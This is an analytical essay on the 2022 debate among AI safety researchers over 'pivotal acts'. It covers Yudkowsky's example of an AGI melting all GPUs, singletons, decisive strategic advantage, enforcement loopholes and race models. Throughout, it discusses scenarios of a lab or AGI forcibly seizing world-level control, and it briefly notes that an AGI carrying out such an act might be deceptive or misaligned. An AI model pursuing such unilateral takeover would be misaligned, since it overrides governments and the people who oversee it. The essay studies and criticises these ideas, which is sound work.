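# The 2022 dispute over "pivotal acts" and its reputational cost for AI governance work

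## Pivotal acts, singletons and decisive strategic advantage

In AI safety research, a pivotal act is one large action, usually by the first group with a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), that stops anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. An AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had spent two decades on the dangers of such systems, gave the example of an AGI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train and run most large AI systems. Andrew Critch, also an AI safety researcher, replied in 2022 that even planning such an act does harm, and others joined in on both sides.

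The argument also reached people who took no part in it. People who work in AI governance research and advocate for laws, institutions and agreements to steer AI development, and they need officials to take them seriously. An official who hears that AI safety researchers talk about melting the world's computers might well stop listening to their other proposals. Whether that happened is a separate question from who had the better argument, and it has to be settled by evidence.

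### The people, the forums and the order of events

Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI works on alignment, the problem of getting a very capable AI to pursue what its builders intend. Rohin Shah, who summarised Yudkowsky's views for the Alignment Newsletter (2022), described him as a well-known pessimist about averting an AI catastrophe. Critch had worked at MIRI before he moved to the University of California, Berkeley. Yudkowsky and Critch both thought AGI could kill everyone, but disagreed about what a responsible group should prepare to do about it.

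Most of the dispute took place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum about reasoning and AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and whose donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. The GPU example, which became the standard illustration of a pivotal act, began as a remark Yudkowsky typed during a conversation on Discord, a messaging service. MIRI had set up channels there, where he argued with less pessimistic researchers, and it then published the logs with very little editing.

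The AI labs people had in mind were mainly DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In early 2022 OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and few governments treated AGI as a policy issue. The AI governance field consisted of a handful of university centres and think tanks. Many of their staff read the same forums and depended on the same donors as the technical researchers. The field was so small that one prominent person's remarks could plausibly affect how outsiders saw everyone else.

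In November 2021, MIRI published the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky that includes the GPU example. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the last discussion in the series, followed in March 2022. Critch posted his first criticism in April 2022. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky listed his reasons for expecting the first powerful AGI to kill everyone, came out in June 2022, and Critch's second post followed later that month. Critch's April post, the best-known criticism of pivotal acts, therefore came before *AGI Ruin*, the best-known statement of the case for them, and could not have been a reply to it.

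### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

The terms "singleton" and "decisive strategic advantage" come from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and would have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

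A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also allowed for a universal, self-enforcing moral code, provided that it led to coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but he was not simply recommending one. If a single state adopts a ruinous system, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad singleton would lack these checks because it would have no neighbours. Bostrom also warned that creating a singleton by force could bring substantial losses and risks while opposing powers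 could still resist.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, led an online discussion of the chapter on the subject, which shows how hard that standard is to meet. One participant proposed the United States in 1945 as an example, arguing that with a monopoly on atomic bombs and no moral restraint, it might have struck Soviet cities, replenished its stock and gone on to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace added that even if the country could have done it, a small group inside the country would have found it hard. The participants also disagreed about Cortés and Pizarro,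 who each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Disease and large numbers of local allies contributed heavily to those conquests, although one participant pointed out that an AGI could recruit local allies too.

According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry, the advantage is relative to its time, and domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since a dominant power may have to be safe from every present and future attack. The holder of such an advantage can also leave it unused. The United States may have held one for a few years after 1945, but no singleton resulted. A singleton could also form without one, if states gradually merged into a world republic and none of them had been in a position to conquer the others.

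### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed many of the articles on AI alignment, has a written definition of the term. Its *Pivotal act* entry reserves the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It calls this a guarded term, meaning one that people (here, researchers) will be tempted to stretch but should not. Someone with a grant for AI safety might prefer to write a paper on self-driving lorries and unemployment because they know they can finish it. They might then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. Even if each step is true, the paper would be one small input among thousands, and the entry excludes anything whose importance depends on such a chain.

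It explains the threshold with a pack of cards. The aces are superintelligences, the red ones good and the black ones fatal, and somebody deals until an ace turns up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, or made the dealing 1% slower, would be highly desirable but not pivotal. By this standard, neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is pivotal. Making people much more intelligent than anyone alive today might qualify, as might a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage.

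Until late 2021 the entry defined a pivotal event as one that made a large difference for good or ill, which included an AI killing everyone. On 16 November 2021, while readers were discussing the newly published conversation, one of them rewrote the entry with Yudkowsky's agreement and restricted the term to beneficial acts, which was how researchers already used it. The old definition also confused questions such as "how hard is a pivotal act?", because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. Disasters are now called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covers both disasters and pivotal acts.

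After the edit, only beneficial acts qualify, so an attempt that goes wrong does not count as a pivotal act, and a critic of pivotal acts can sound opposed to saving the world. Critch objected to people planning and attempting such acts, which differs from objecting to the acts as defined because nobody can know beforehand that an attempt will succeed. "Beneficial" is also relative to human extinction. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

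Arbital's definition doesn't mention a single actor, the use of force or even AI. In the conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky meant something narrower, an act that whoever builds AGI first must use it to carry out so that later builders don't destroy the world. Most of the dispute concerns this narrower sense, and many people probably never knew there was another. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post, says that the term spread quickly once MIRI released the conversations, and that most people seem to have picked it up from context without reading the Arbital entry. This is an impression, not a survey finding, but it fits how loosely both sides later used the term.

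### Four cases

"Pivotal act" describes an action by its consequences, "decisive strategic advantage" describes how much power an actor has, and "singleton" describes how the world is organised. People confuse the terms because some scenarios involve all three.

| Case | Is it a pivotal act? | Does it need a decisive strategic advantage? | Does it create a singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company destroys all rival chips once | Borderline | No | No |
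| A company also goes on preventing their replacement | Yes, if the ban holds and the result is good | In practice, yes | Probably |
| An AGI runs human brain emulations that work on safety | Yes, on Arbital's definition | No, though it might produce one | No |
| States agree on a treaty that bans AGI | Borderline; yes, if it lasts | No | Only if no state can leave or defy it |

Suppose that a company destroys every chip its rivals own and then stops. Manufacturers would start rebuilding at once. Within a generation at most, the world would have its chips back, along with better algorithms that need fewer of them, so the strike would delay other AGI projects without preventing them. Somebody who expects AGI within two years could reasonably answer that a delay is enough, because ten more years would multiply the time left for safety research several times over and might improve the odds enough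 to matter. The strike requires only the means to destroy and does nothing to protect the company afterwards, so its own government could arrest the staff the next morning and take the AGI.

If the company instead stays on guard and destroys every replacement GPU, AGI development stops for as long as the guard lasts. The phrase "melt all GPUs", taken literally, omits this continued enforcement, which the plan depends on. The company would have to defeat any state that tried to rebuild, including nuclear powers, year after year. It is hard to see how it could do that without a decisive strategic advantage, since machines that can find and melt every GPU could presumably destroy other targets too.

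Whether the company would also be a singleton depends on how much a singleton has to control. The company can clearly put down threats to its own supremacy, but it doesn't set taxes or draw borders. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and merely enforce certain background conditions, which fits a company that polices chips and leaves everything else alone. A participant in Grace's discussion likewise imagined an AI that blocks existential catastrophes but otherwise lets human development continue normally. Another proposed a singleton that could halt evolutionary selection pressures and do nothing else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he was not sure what a singleton with so limited a capacity would mean. But Bostrom's definition depends on what the agency is able to control, and a company that could overrule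 every government about chips could probably overrule them about taxes too.

The brain emulation example comes from Arbital. A restricted AI builds a device that scans human brains, and its operators use it to run fifty researchers as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so each day gives them about 27 years to work. The researchers still have to solve alignment and may fail, so this does not in itself save the world. It counts as pivotal because it replaces a rushed race with practically unlimited time to check the work, and it requires no conquest or destruction. The case is less clear under the narrower use of the term, since other groups remain free to build a dangerous AGI in the meantime. If the emulations also watched those groups and stepped in when one came close, the plan would start to resemble the company that polices chips. Fifty experts with centuries to think might well also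 invent something that gave their operators a decisive strategic advantage, even if nobody had planned for it.

A treaty needs neither AGI nor a dominant party. Arbital lists a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as a borderline case of a pivotal act. A treaty is a weaker arrangement, so it would have to hold for a long time to qualify. It fits better with what Critch called a pivotal process, in which many institutions reach the same protective outcome through many steps. A treaty that states may leave at will creates no singleton, but one with compulsory inspections, force against violators and no right to withdraw would come close, at least where AI is concerned. A treaty weak enough to avoid creating a singleton is therefore less likely to qualify as a pivotal act, because a ban that a determined state can ignore is unlikely to make much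 difference a billion years later.

Much of the dispute is about who agreed to what, which none of the three terms covers. The company acts unilaterally, without the agreement of the others it affects, while the states that sign a treaty have consented to it. The company may have the power to impose a ban but lack legitimacy, the right to make and enforce that decision for others. Unilateral action also raises the problem of the unilateralist's curse. If several groups could each carry out a harmful act, the harm occurs even if only the most optimistic of them chooses to act. Politicians work within the Overton window, the range of proposals that people can make in public without being dismissed as extreme. Yudkowsky told Ngo that no act powerful enough to be pivotal lay inside it, and he chose the GPU example partly for that reason.

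## What the GPU example was meant to show

The GPU example came up on 5 September 2021, nine minutes into a conversation between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Ngo had asked what types of AI Yudkowsky was thinking of when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky replied that somebody would have to use an AGI to stop others from destroying the world, and he used melting all GPUs to indicate how powerful that AGI would need to be. The example began as an answer to a technical question, although he added in the same message that it also raised a political problem.

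Yudkowsky repeated the argument in June 2022, in items 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI published. He expected several groups to build AGI within months or years of the first, and thought the leading groups would only postpone the disaster by holding back. In his view, an AI weak enough to be safe can't stop the remaining groups, so the first group has to do something very large with a powerful AI. He asked people who summarised the conversation not to present any single point as his main one, because what he argued depended on what the other person doubted.

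### Several builders and little time

In the conversation, Yudkowsky expected a period of three months to two years in which only a very few groups had AGI. This was his best case, which assumed that people had already resolved many other social difficulties. In *AGI Ruin* he wrote that two years after the first actor could destroy the world, five others could too, and elsewhere in the list he used gaps of six months, one year and three years. He reasoned that because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms, weaker and weaker actors, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build an AGI.

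The trend is plausible, but Yudkowsky didn't explain how he arrived at the numbers, and they matter a great deal. Governments could hardly negotiate a treaty in three months, but they might manage it in three years if they were frightened enough. Ngo said he was unsure how the geopolitics would work and how long it would take to get from near-human-level AI to an AGI that threatens humanity's existence. He also complained that the pivotal act framing "builds in doom by default". It assumes that the world ends unless somebody intervenes, so a person who merely thinks that things might go better appears to have no plan. He agreed to argue within the framing anyway. He later explained that he knew less about geopolitics than about how minds work, and that geopolitics was more sensitive for him to discuss in public. As a result, the two men hardly examined the political half of the argument.

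In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to *AGI Ruin* later that June, Paul Christiano doubted that the later groups would arrive in a world much like today's. He argued that before any AI can overpower humanity with molecular machines, somewhat weaker systems will either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced research and development. If he is right, a careless latecomer would face much better defences than anyone has now. If one group instead goes from ordinary AI to something overwhelming within weeks, nobody has time to build those defences, and Yudkowsky's view is closer to the truth. Christiano still expected AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years, and possibly within months.

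Yudkowsky wrote that if all the powerful actors refrained from building AGI, they would delay the deadline but not remove it, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. He saw little sign of even that joint restraint, noting that some large labs, such as Facebook AI Research, had leaders who openly disdained talk of AGI safety.

Christiano accepted much of this. He described a ban on powerful AI as a difficult policy problem that requires cooperation between states, which has often failed even when the stakes were clear. In 2019 he had put the chance that humanity would rise to such a challenge at about even, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his estimate. But he thought Yudkowsky was comparing the options badly. A pivotal act works only if the first group aligns a very powerful AGI, which Yudkowsky considered extremely unlikely, and then also manages to stop everybody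 else. Suppose the group has a 5% chance of aligning the AGI and, if it does, a 50% chance of stopping everybody else. The plan then succeeds 2.5% of the time, so a 3% chance of an effective agreement between governments would be the better bet. These figures are only illustrative, but for the argument to hold, Yudkowsky has to be even more pessimistic about governments than he is about alignment.

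Christiano thought that someone who knew government in detail might be entitled to that much confidence, but that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have that knowledge. Yudkowsky could answer that an agreement has to last after it is signed, and that it gets harder to police each year as computing gets cheaper. That is a reasonable point about treaties, but it applies just as much to a ban that one company imposes, as the technical problems with the GPU example show.

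### Why a weak, safe system would not be enough

Many people hope that the first group could use its AI for something modest. Yudkowsky told Ngo that this was a major point of disagreement for him, because a lot of optimism about AI depends on it. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that if people wanted only safety, they could build a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop another lab from destroying the world six months later.

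Yudkowsky tested modest proposals by asking whether people could carry them out without AGI. If they could, he asked why they weren't already doing so. If they couldn't, the system would have to work out things that people can't, and it would no longer be weak enough to be safe. He concluded that "pivotal weak acts" do not exist. He was open to the idea in principle, and told Ngo that if anyone had found a pivotal act that required only proving mathematical theorems, it would at once have become the obvious line of research.

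Ngo offered two candidates on 8 September. The first was that an AI might help monitor every potential AGI project, so that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either suspecting the other of racing in secret. Yudkowsky replied that states don't behave like that, and that any version they would accept would be too weak once the know-how had spread. He added that the plan relied so little on the AI that people could try it now, though he asked them not to because he expected it to backfire badly. The second was to give the main decision-makers arguments or demonstrations that would scare them into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky classed this as superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to try to align.

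That last answer seems too quick. A lab can persuade officials without manipulating them by letting them watch an AI break into a test network, and their own experts can check the result. Asking "why not do it now?" also assumes that only the AI changes. Governments might accept a level of inspection they refuse today after a serious accident, or when better tools make it cheaper. A plan that is impossible now can therefore become possible in five years without any superhuman system. Yudkowsky's dilemma works against proposals that depend only on technical ability, but much less well against those that depend on what governments are willing to do.

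The other modest use is alignment research itself, which Ngo had suggested on the first day. Yudkowsky thought it more dangerous than designing molecular machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Christiano disagreed, expecting AI systems to generate ideas, find problems in them and suggest repairs well before they became catastrophically dangerous. He also expected them to speed up alignment research greatly by the time they could double the pace of AI research. He argued that people could check the results, because in almost every field it is much easier to verify a solution than to find one. Alignment may be an exception, because a flawed method might pass every test on weak systems and fail on the first one powerful enough to do lasting harm.

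In a later instalment of his exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo begins his own case by observing that AI systems very far from general intelligence have already solved several of the field's "grand challenges". This supports the view that narrow systems can do a surprising amount, but it doesn't yet identify a narrow achievement that would stop a careless lab, which Yudkowsky kept asking for.

### Whether it has to be a single large act

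Even if weak systems can't stop every rival, the first group might do many useful things instead of one decisive thing. Christiano considered the idea of a pivotal act misguided for this reason. Aligned AI could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up what he called the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For instance, if well-behaved systems already do most of the profitable work, a rogue system has less to gain quickly. None of these measures has to be pivotal to greatly reduce the danger. Ten measures that each remove a fifth of the remaining risk would together leave only about 11% of it (0.8^10), yet none would come near Arbital's standard.

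The calculation assumes that the ten measures fail independently of one another. In Yudkowsky's view, if one reckless lab ignores the research, the demonstrations and the warnings, all ten fail together and the world ends anyway. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can reduce the danger bit by bit, or whether it comes from a single gap that remains until somebody closes it. The answer depends on how large an advantage the last reckless builder would gain, and nobody in 2022 had direct evidence about that.

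*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a middle position by replacing "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", a term that leaves open what form the protection would take but still requires some aligned AI capable enough to provide it. It also notes that the GPU example assumes one approach to alignment, corrigibility, in which the AI accepts correction from its operators. If an AI had fully learned human values instead, its operators might not need to pick a single task for it.

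### An example he could disown

Yudkowsky's full version was to build self-replicating "nanosystems", machines of molecular size, release them into the open air, and use them "(only)" to melt all GPUs. Melting only GPUs was most of the difficulty, because the machines would have to spread across the planet, recognise a GPU wherever it was, and leave people and vital infrastructure unharmed. Their builders couldn't learn from a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice. Yudkowsky therefore thought it a poor plan, and said that he had another act in mind that would be easier to align.

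Yudkowsky used the example of melting GPUs because he thought it required roughly as much power as a real pivotal act and was roughly as far outside the Overton window. If anybody said "How dare you?!", he could answer that he didn't actually plan to do it. In *AGI Ruin* he called it a "mild overestimate" of the power needed. He explained that if melting GPUs were exactly the least that would suffice, it would be the correct thing to do, and he could no longer deny advocating it.

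Yudkowsky's denial, that he meant the GPU example only to convey the size of the act he had in mind, is honest but limited. He agrees with critics that the plan is technically reckless, but he doesn't answer the objection that a private group would be destroying other people's property and overruling their governments. He said in the same message that his preferred act was also outside the Overton window.

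Yudkowsky also left his preferred act unnamed, so nobody could compare its harms with those of the example. He may have had good reason, since a published plan could help somebody carry it out badly. One forum reader allowed for this but added that outsiders also have to consider that people who think they have a workable plan may be deluding themselves. A policymaker would have even more reason for suspicion, having heard only that the real proposal is about as unacceptable as the one Yudkowsky has disowned.

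Readers on LessWrong disagreed about whether the device worked. One asked whether it had ever reassured anyone who was concerned, given that burning the world's GPUs would be an act of war and the substitute was similarly extreme. Another replied that it reassured them, arguing that people in policy discussions tend to hear any concrete proposal as advocacy and that the indirection makes clear the discussion is theoretical. Two comments on a sympathetic forum are no evidence of how an official would react. Yudkowsky's tone did not help, since he wrote that the example let him give reassuring explanations to "children" who became indignant at the idea of doing anything except letting the world end.

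Yudkowsky could have chosen a less hostile example, such as Arbital's brain emulations, which destroy nobody's property. But he wanted his audience to see the political problem as well as the technical one, and a friendly example would have hidden it. The GPU example shows how objectionable a pivotal act would probably be. However, his denial that he was proposing it encourages people to set that objection aside.

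### Hassabis and Singapore

After MIRI published the conversation in November 2021, a LessWrong reader asked whether Yudkowsky expected a major government, or a coalition of them, to back the team that melted the GPUs. If not, the reader expected the nearest authorities to arrest the team, confiscate its AGI and put it to other uses.

Yudkowsky replied that he saw no realistic way for anyone to get into the necessary position, even if they had solved alignment. He could half imagine one exception, in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suddenly made an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He did not expect the owners of the big AI labs, or the governments of the countries where the labs operated, to knowingly go along with any deliberate pivotal act. This left a "sociological problem" in addition to alignment, and he did not know how to solve it, although it looked a lot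 less impossible to him than alignment did.

This is a large admission because, by Yudkowsky's account, a complete plan needs both an aligned AGI and somebody with the authority or the protection to use it. He had thought about alignment for years, but his best suggestion for the politics was a guess about one executive and one small state. The reader who had asked the question said they hadn't realised until then that his pivotal act had a significant political component, and suggested that he mention it more often. They worried that somebody might miraculously solve alignment and the world might still be lost because nobody had worked on the politics.

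The reader also doubted that Singapore would be enough. Larger governments would be tempted to seize the AGI and the team, and a small country that had just destroyed a lot of valuable foreign property would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure. Another participant tentatively suggested that Singapore would look less attractive to threaten if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. That may well be true, but it changes the plan, because Singapore would then be safe only through other countries' fear of what else the machines might melt, and the team would be relying on a general power to destroy.

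### From one act of destruction to lasting enforcement

People can't simply destroy the world's GPUs with existing weapons, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that it would take an AGI. One reader asked whether a few high-altitude nuclear explosions could burn out the GPUs with an electromagnetic pulse. Another answered that power grids and pipelines would be vulnerable but electronics not connected to long wires would almost certainly survive, which means the pulse would leave many of the GPUs intact.

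An AGI that melted every GPU would still face several technical problems, most of which readers raised. Ordinary processors, or CPUs, can do much of the same work. A participant recalled research from about five years earlier in which a large group of CPUs had competed with the GPUs of the time, though the researchers may all have worked for Intel, which sells CPUs. Chip designers could also study which features the GPU-melting machines detected, then disguise an AI chip as something permitted. A ban based on total computing power would need a way to handle projects that spread their calculations over thousands of home computers. Destroying more kinds of hardware could close each of these loopholes, but companies use that hardware to run supply chains and much of the rest of the economy.

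Factories are easier to find than chips, and one reader counted only three or four that mattered for advanced AI hardware, so an enforcer could watch them closely. But with so few factories, governments could also restrict the supply of chips through ordinary policy. The reader thought this would probably gain more time than burning all GPUs once, which would unite people against whoever had done it.

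Better algorithms are a harder problem. By the standard of *AGI Ruin*, a halt removes the deadline only if software stops improving along with hardware, and melting chips doesn't directly stop software progress. If new algorithms halved the computing power needed for an AGI every two years, then after twenty years somebody could build one with about a thousandth of the original amount. An enforcer who had started with warehouses full of chips would have to move on to much smaller machines. Research would probably slow down a good deal without large computers for experiments, but as long as it continued, the ban would have to become stricter.

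Yudkowsky was aware of much of this. In the version he said would count as pivotal, the machines melt the GPU farms and also prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU. He also counted, as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act, whatever the group performing it had to do to keep things from falling apart immediately afterwards. When readers raised the loopholes, one participant replied that further moves might be necessary, but that a group in this position would be able to make them. It probably would, and that capability is also what makes the plan so alarming. "Mild overestimate" may be a fair description of the machines, but it is misleading about the politics, since surveillance and repeated force would have to follow.

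States would have little reason to believe that the enforcer would stop at chips. Yudkowsky wrote that if the machines could find and melt GPUs safely, it would probably not be much harder to make them melt other things, or to threaten to. Christiano argued that a lab with enough hard power to restrict computers could also use it to dictate a new world order, and that existing states would be correct to see the lab as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be to take over the world covertly, how strongly governments would respond, and how "toxic" such a plan was. A promise to police only GPUs would not remove the threat, since no state could hold the lab to it.

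Another participant in the forum discussions explicitly connected "pivotal act" to "singleton", arguing that to carry out anything that deserved to be called pivotal, the AGI's builders would in effect have to become a world government. Somebody had suggested an alternative in which nanomachines would be extremely hard to eradicate but would do nothing except destroy GPUs. The world would then have a rule about chips without anyone governing it. The participant expected people to find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU. If the definition is fixed, people will eventually evade the ban, and if somebody can update it, that person controls which computers the world may have.

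The conclusion doesn't extend to every pivotal act. Brain emulations could solve alignment without policing anyone, and Christiano's many smaller measures don't need an enforcer with overwhelming force. Yudkowsky didn't propose permanent enforcement either. He described AGI development as suspended indefinitely "pending an unlock", and the ban could presumably end once somebody had solved alignment. But whoever controlled the machines would decide when that had happened, and no government could overrule them.

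## The argument that planning a pivotal act does harm before anyone acts

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, posted on LessWrong on 19 April 2022 and also on the EA Forum, Critch (2022) argued that intending to carry out a pivotal act itself makes a catastrophe more likely. A lab that could melt every GPU in the world would frighten governments whatever it promised, but Critch's objection applies years earlier, when the lab only intends to build the machines to do it. He thought that people who weigh only the consequences of the act leave out much of the harm.

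His argument was about pivotal acts in which a team with a safe AGI forcibly shuts down all other AGI projects. He used "forcibly" for any method, violent or not, that violates or threatens to violate private property or the norms of public communication. A lab might wipe its competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware without hurting anyone, demonstrate a weapon and then bargain, or flood the media with machine-written campaigns until the law closed its rivals down. The argument therefore doesn't apply to plans that are not forcible, such as Arbital's brain emulations.

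### Inside the lab

Critch asked readers to imagine running an institution that planned a pivotal act in 2022, long before anyone had an AGI. It would have to hire people willing to take, or at least tolerate, a highly adversarial stance towards the rest of the world. Such people would distrust neighbouring institutions and collaborate badly with them, and those institutions would stop wanting to help. As the team grew, its members would no longer know each other well, and some would leave for other labs. A recruit who voiced ordinary doubts might sound like an outsider, and colleagues would wonder who would defect when it was time to act. If the team obtained a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors could stop it or prepare their defences.

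These are one experienced person's predictions about how people behave, and some of them look too confident. Armies and intelligence services recruit for openly adversarial work and often keep their staff for decades. But they have a state and a body of law behind them, while a private lab would be preparing something its own government would probably treat as a crime. The prediction about haste seems the strongest because it depends more on incentives than on mood. A team that expects rivals or the police to shut it down risks losing its chance if it waits, even when another month of testing might reveal a fatal flaw in its AI.

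### Who held the intention

Critch's evidence that people thought this way came from his own conversations. He had heard the argument from dozens of people, and at least a dozen of them meant it. When he pressed them, they said that of course AGI labs should shut down other AGI labs by force, because nobody else would. At effective altruist and rationalist events, he had also repeatedly met people who joked that some lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it got AGI, then explained that they didn't really want that. He worried that such jokes would badly frighten anyone who couldn't tell they were exaggerating. He did not think most people in either community agreed with the argument.

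This shows that the view existed, but not how common it was. Critch named nobody, so readers could not check the encounters, and he gave no sign that the dozen had any say over what a lab did. He reported that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold the view, and that every successful research group he talked to was unconvinced by it. That is also an impression, and a lab with such a plan would have good reason to hide it. If he was right about the labs, the harms he described were mostly still to come, and the advocates were urging a plan on companies that didn't want it. In the comments on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a reader who shared his dislike of aggressive unilateral action called this potentially "the worst of both worlds", since the talk did harm and the speakers had little influence over the labs.

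### Racing and fear

Critch argued that if other labs learned that one of them planned to shut the rest down, they would take more risks to avoid coming second. Coming second would now mean losing their influence over the future and the chance to apply their own theories of AI safety. They might also fear for their physical safety, because an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure people nearby. Critch expected word to get out through staff who changed jobs, among other channels. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report he co-wrote, had already described how competing teams might divert resources from safety even when each of them understood the danger.

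A simple model gives the claim about racing some support. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

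Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. These have probability 1/*n*, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(*en*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

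A rival's plan to disable everyone else would raise *e*, because the other teams would lose their work if the rival succeeded. With two teams and µ = 0.5, raising *e* from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the risk of disaster from 37.5% to 50%. This supports the direction of Critch's claim but not any particular size of effect, since nobody can measure *e* for a real lab. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) also includes enmity between two states as a factor that may affect their willingness to cut corners.

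One LessWrong reader didn't believe that the intention to carry out a pivotal act made much difference, because labs already had more than enough reason to race. Later events mostly support this view. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that in 2024 a US government commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. In their account, the mere possibility that whoever gets to superintelligence first could take over the world may set off an arms race, and that possibility exists whatever any lab intends. The LessWrong reader similarly argued that an aligned AGI with a large, long-term task would have its own reason to prevent the end of the world, because that would interfere with the task. Rivals might therefore fear it even if its makers planned no pivotal act.

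The formula from Armstrong and colleagues can be used to test this reply. With two teams and µ = 0.5, raising *e* from 0.9 to 1 increases the risk from about 72% to 75%. With five teams, the risk rises from about 89% to 90%. Extra hostility therefore adds less risk to a race that is already bitter, as the reader supposed, but it does add some. An increase of three percentage points is still large compared with the chance of success that most people would give a pivotal act.

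A plan to shut rivals down can also change the race in a way that doesn't depend on enmity. *Claim*, an informal EA Forum note, considers two equally capable developers who each decide whether to race. In an example with invented values, the present situation is worth 0 to each developer, a catastrophe −1, its own success 1 and its rival's success 0.8, and each attempt has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe.

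If the winner immediately controls all other AI development, the world takes the gamble only once, however many developers race. A developer who expects the other to race faces the 60% risk either way, so it does better by trying to win, with an expected value of −0.24 compared with −0.28 for staying out. Mutual restraint is also stable, since a developer that breaks it lowers its expected value from 0 to −0.2, but each has to trust the other. If the winner can't stop the loser, a second racer adds a second gamble and raises the chance of catastrophe to 84%. Joining the race then has an expected value of about −0.70, compared with −0.28 for staying out, so only mutual restraint is stable.

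The note's author warned that the results had not been carefully checked, but the arithmetic holds in this case. It supports Critch's argument, because the prospect of total control makes a race possible that would otherwise collapse. It also shows why pivotal acts attract people, since once both developers are racing, the winner's control keeps the risk at 60% instead of 84%. The game leaves out any increase in danger from hurrying, which is the subject of *Racing to the Precipice*.

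Experiments give some further support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which people often took greater risks when a contest was closer to winner-take-all. The participants behaved roughly as Critch expected labs to behave, though taking part in an experiment is different from running an AI lab.

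### Emergency powers and who holds them

Critch agreed with what he called Idea A, that humanity should develop the means to disable hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI had leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible nation was developing one unsafely. He suggested non-nuclear devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, and preferred them to explosives or brainwashing campaigns because they would do less damage to everything else. He opposed Idea B, that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build such devices.

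One of his reasons applies even if nobody learns of the plan in advance. A developer would probably have its AGI carry out the attack, or at least design it, and the AGI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways that nobody understood. The distinction between a developer and a public agency matters here, because an agency with pulse devices needn't rely on an AGI at all. The agency also isn't competing to build one, so its readiness to act gives a careful lab no extra reason to hurry.

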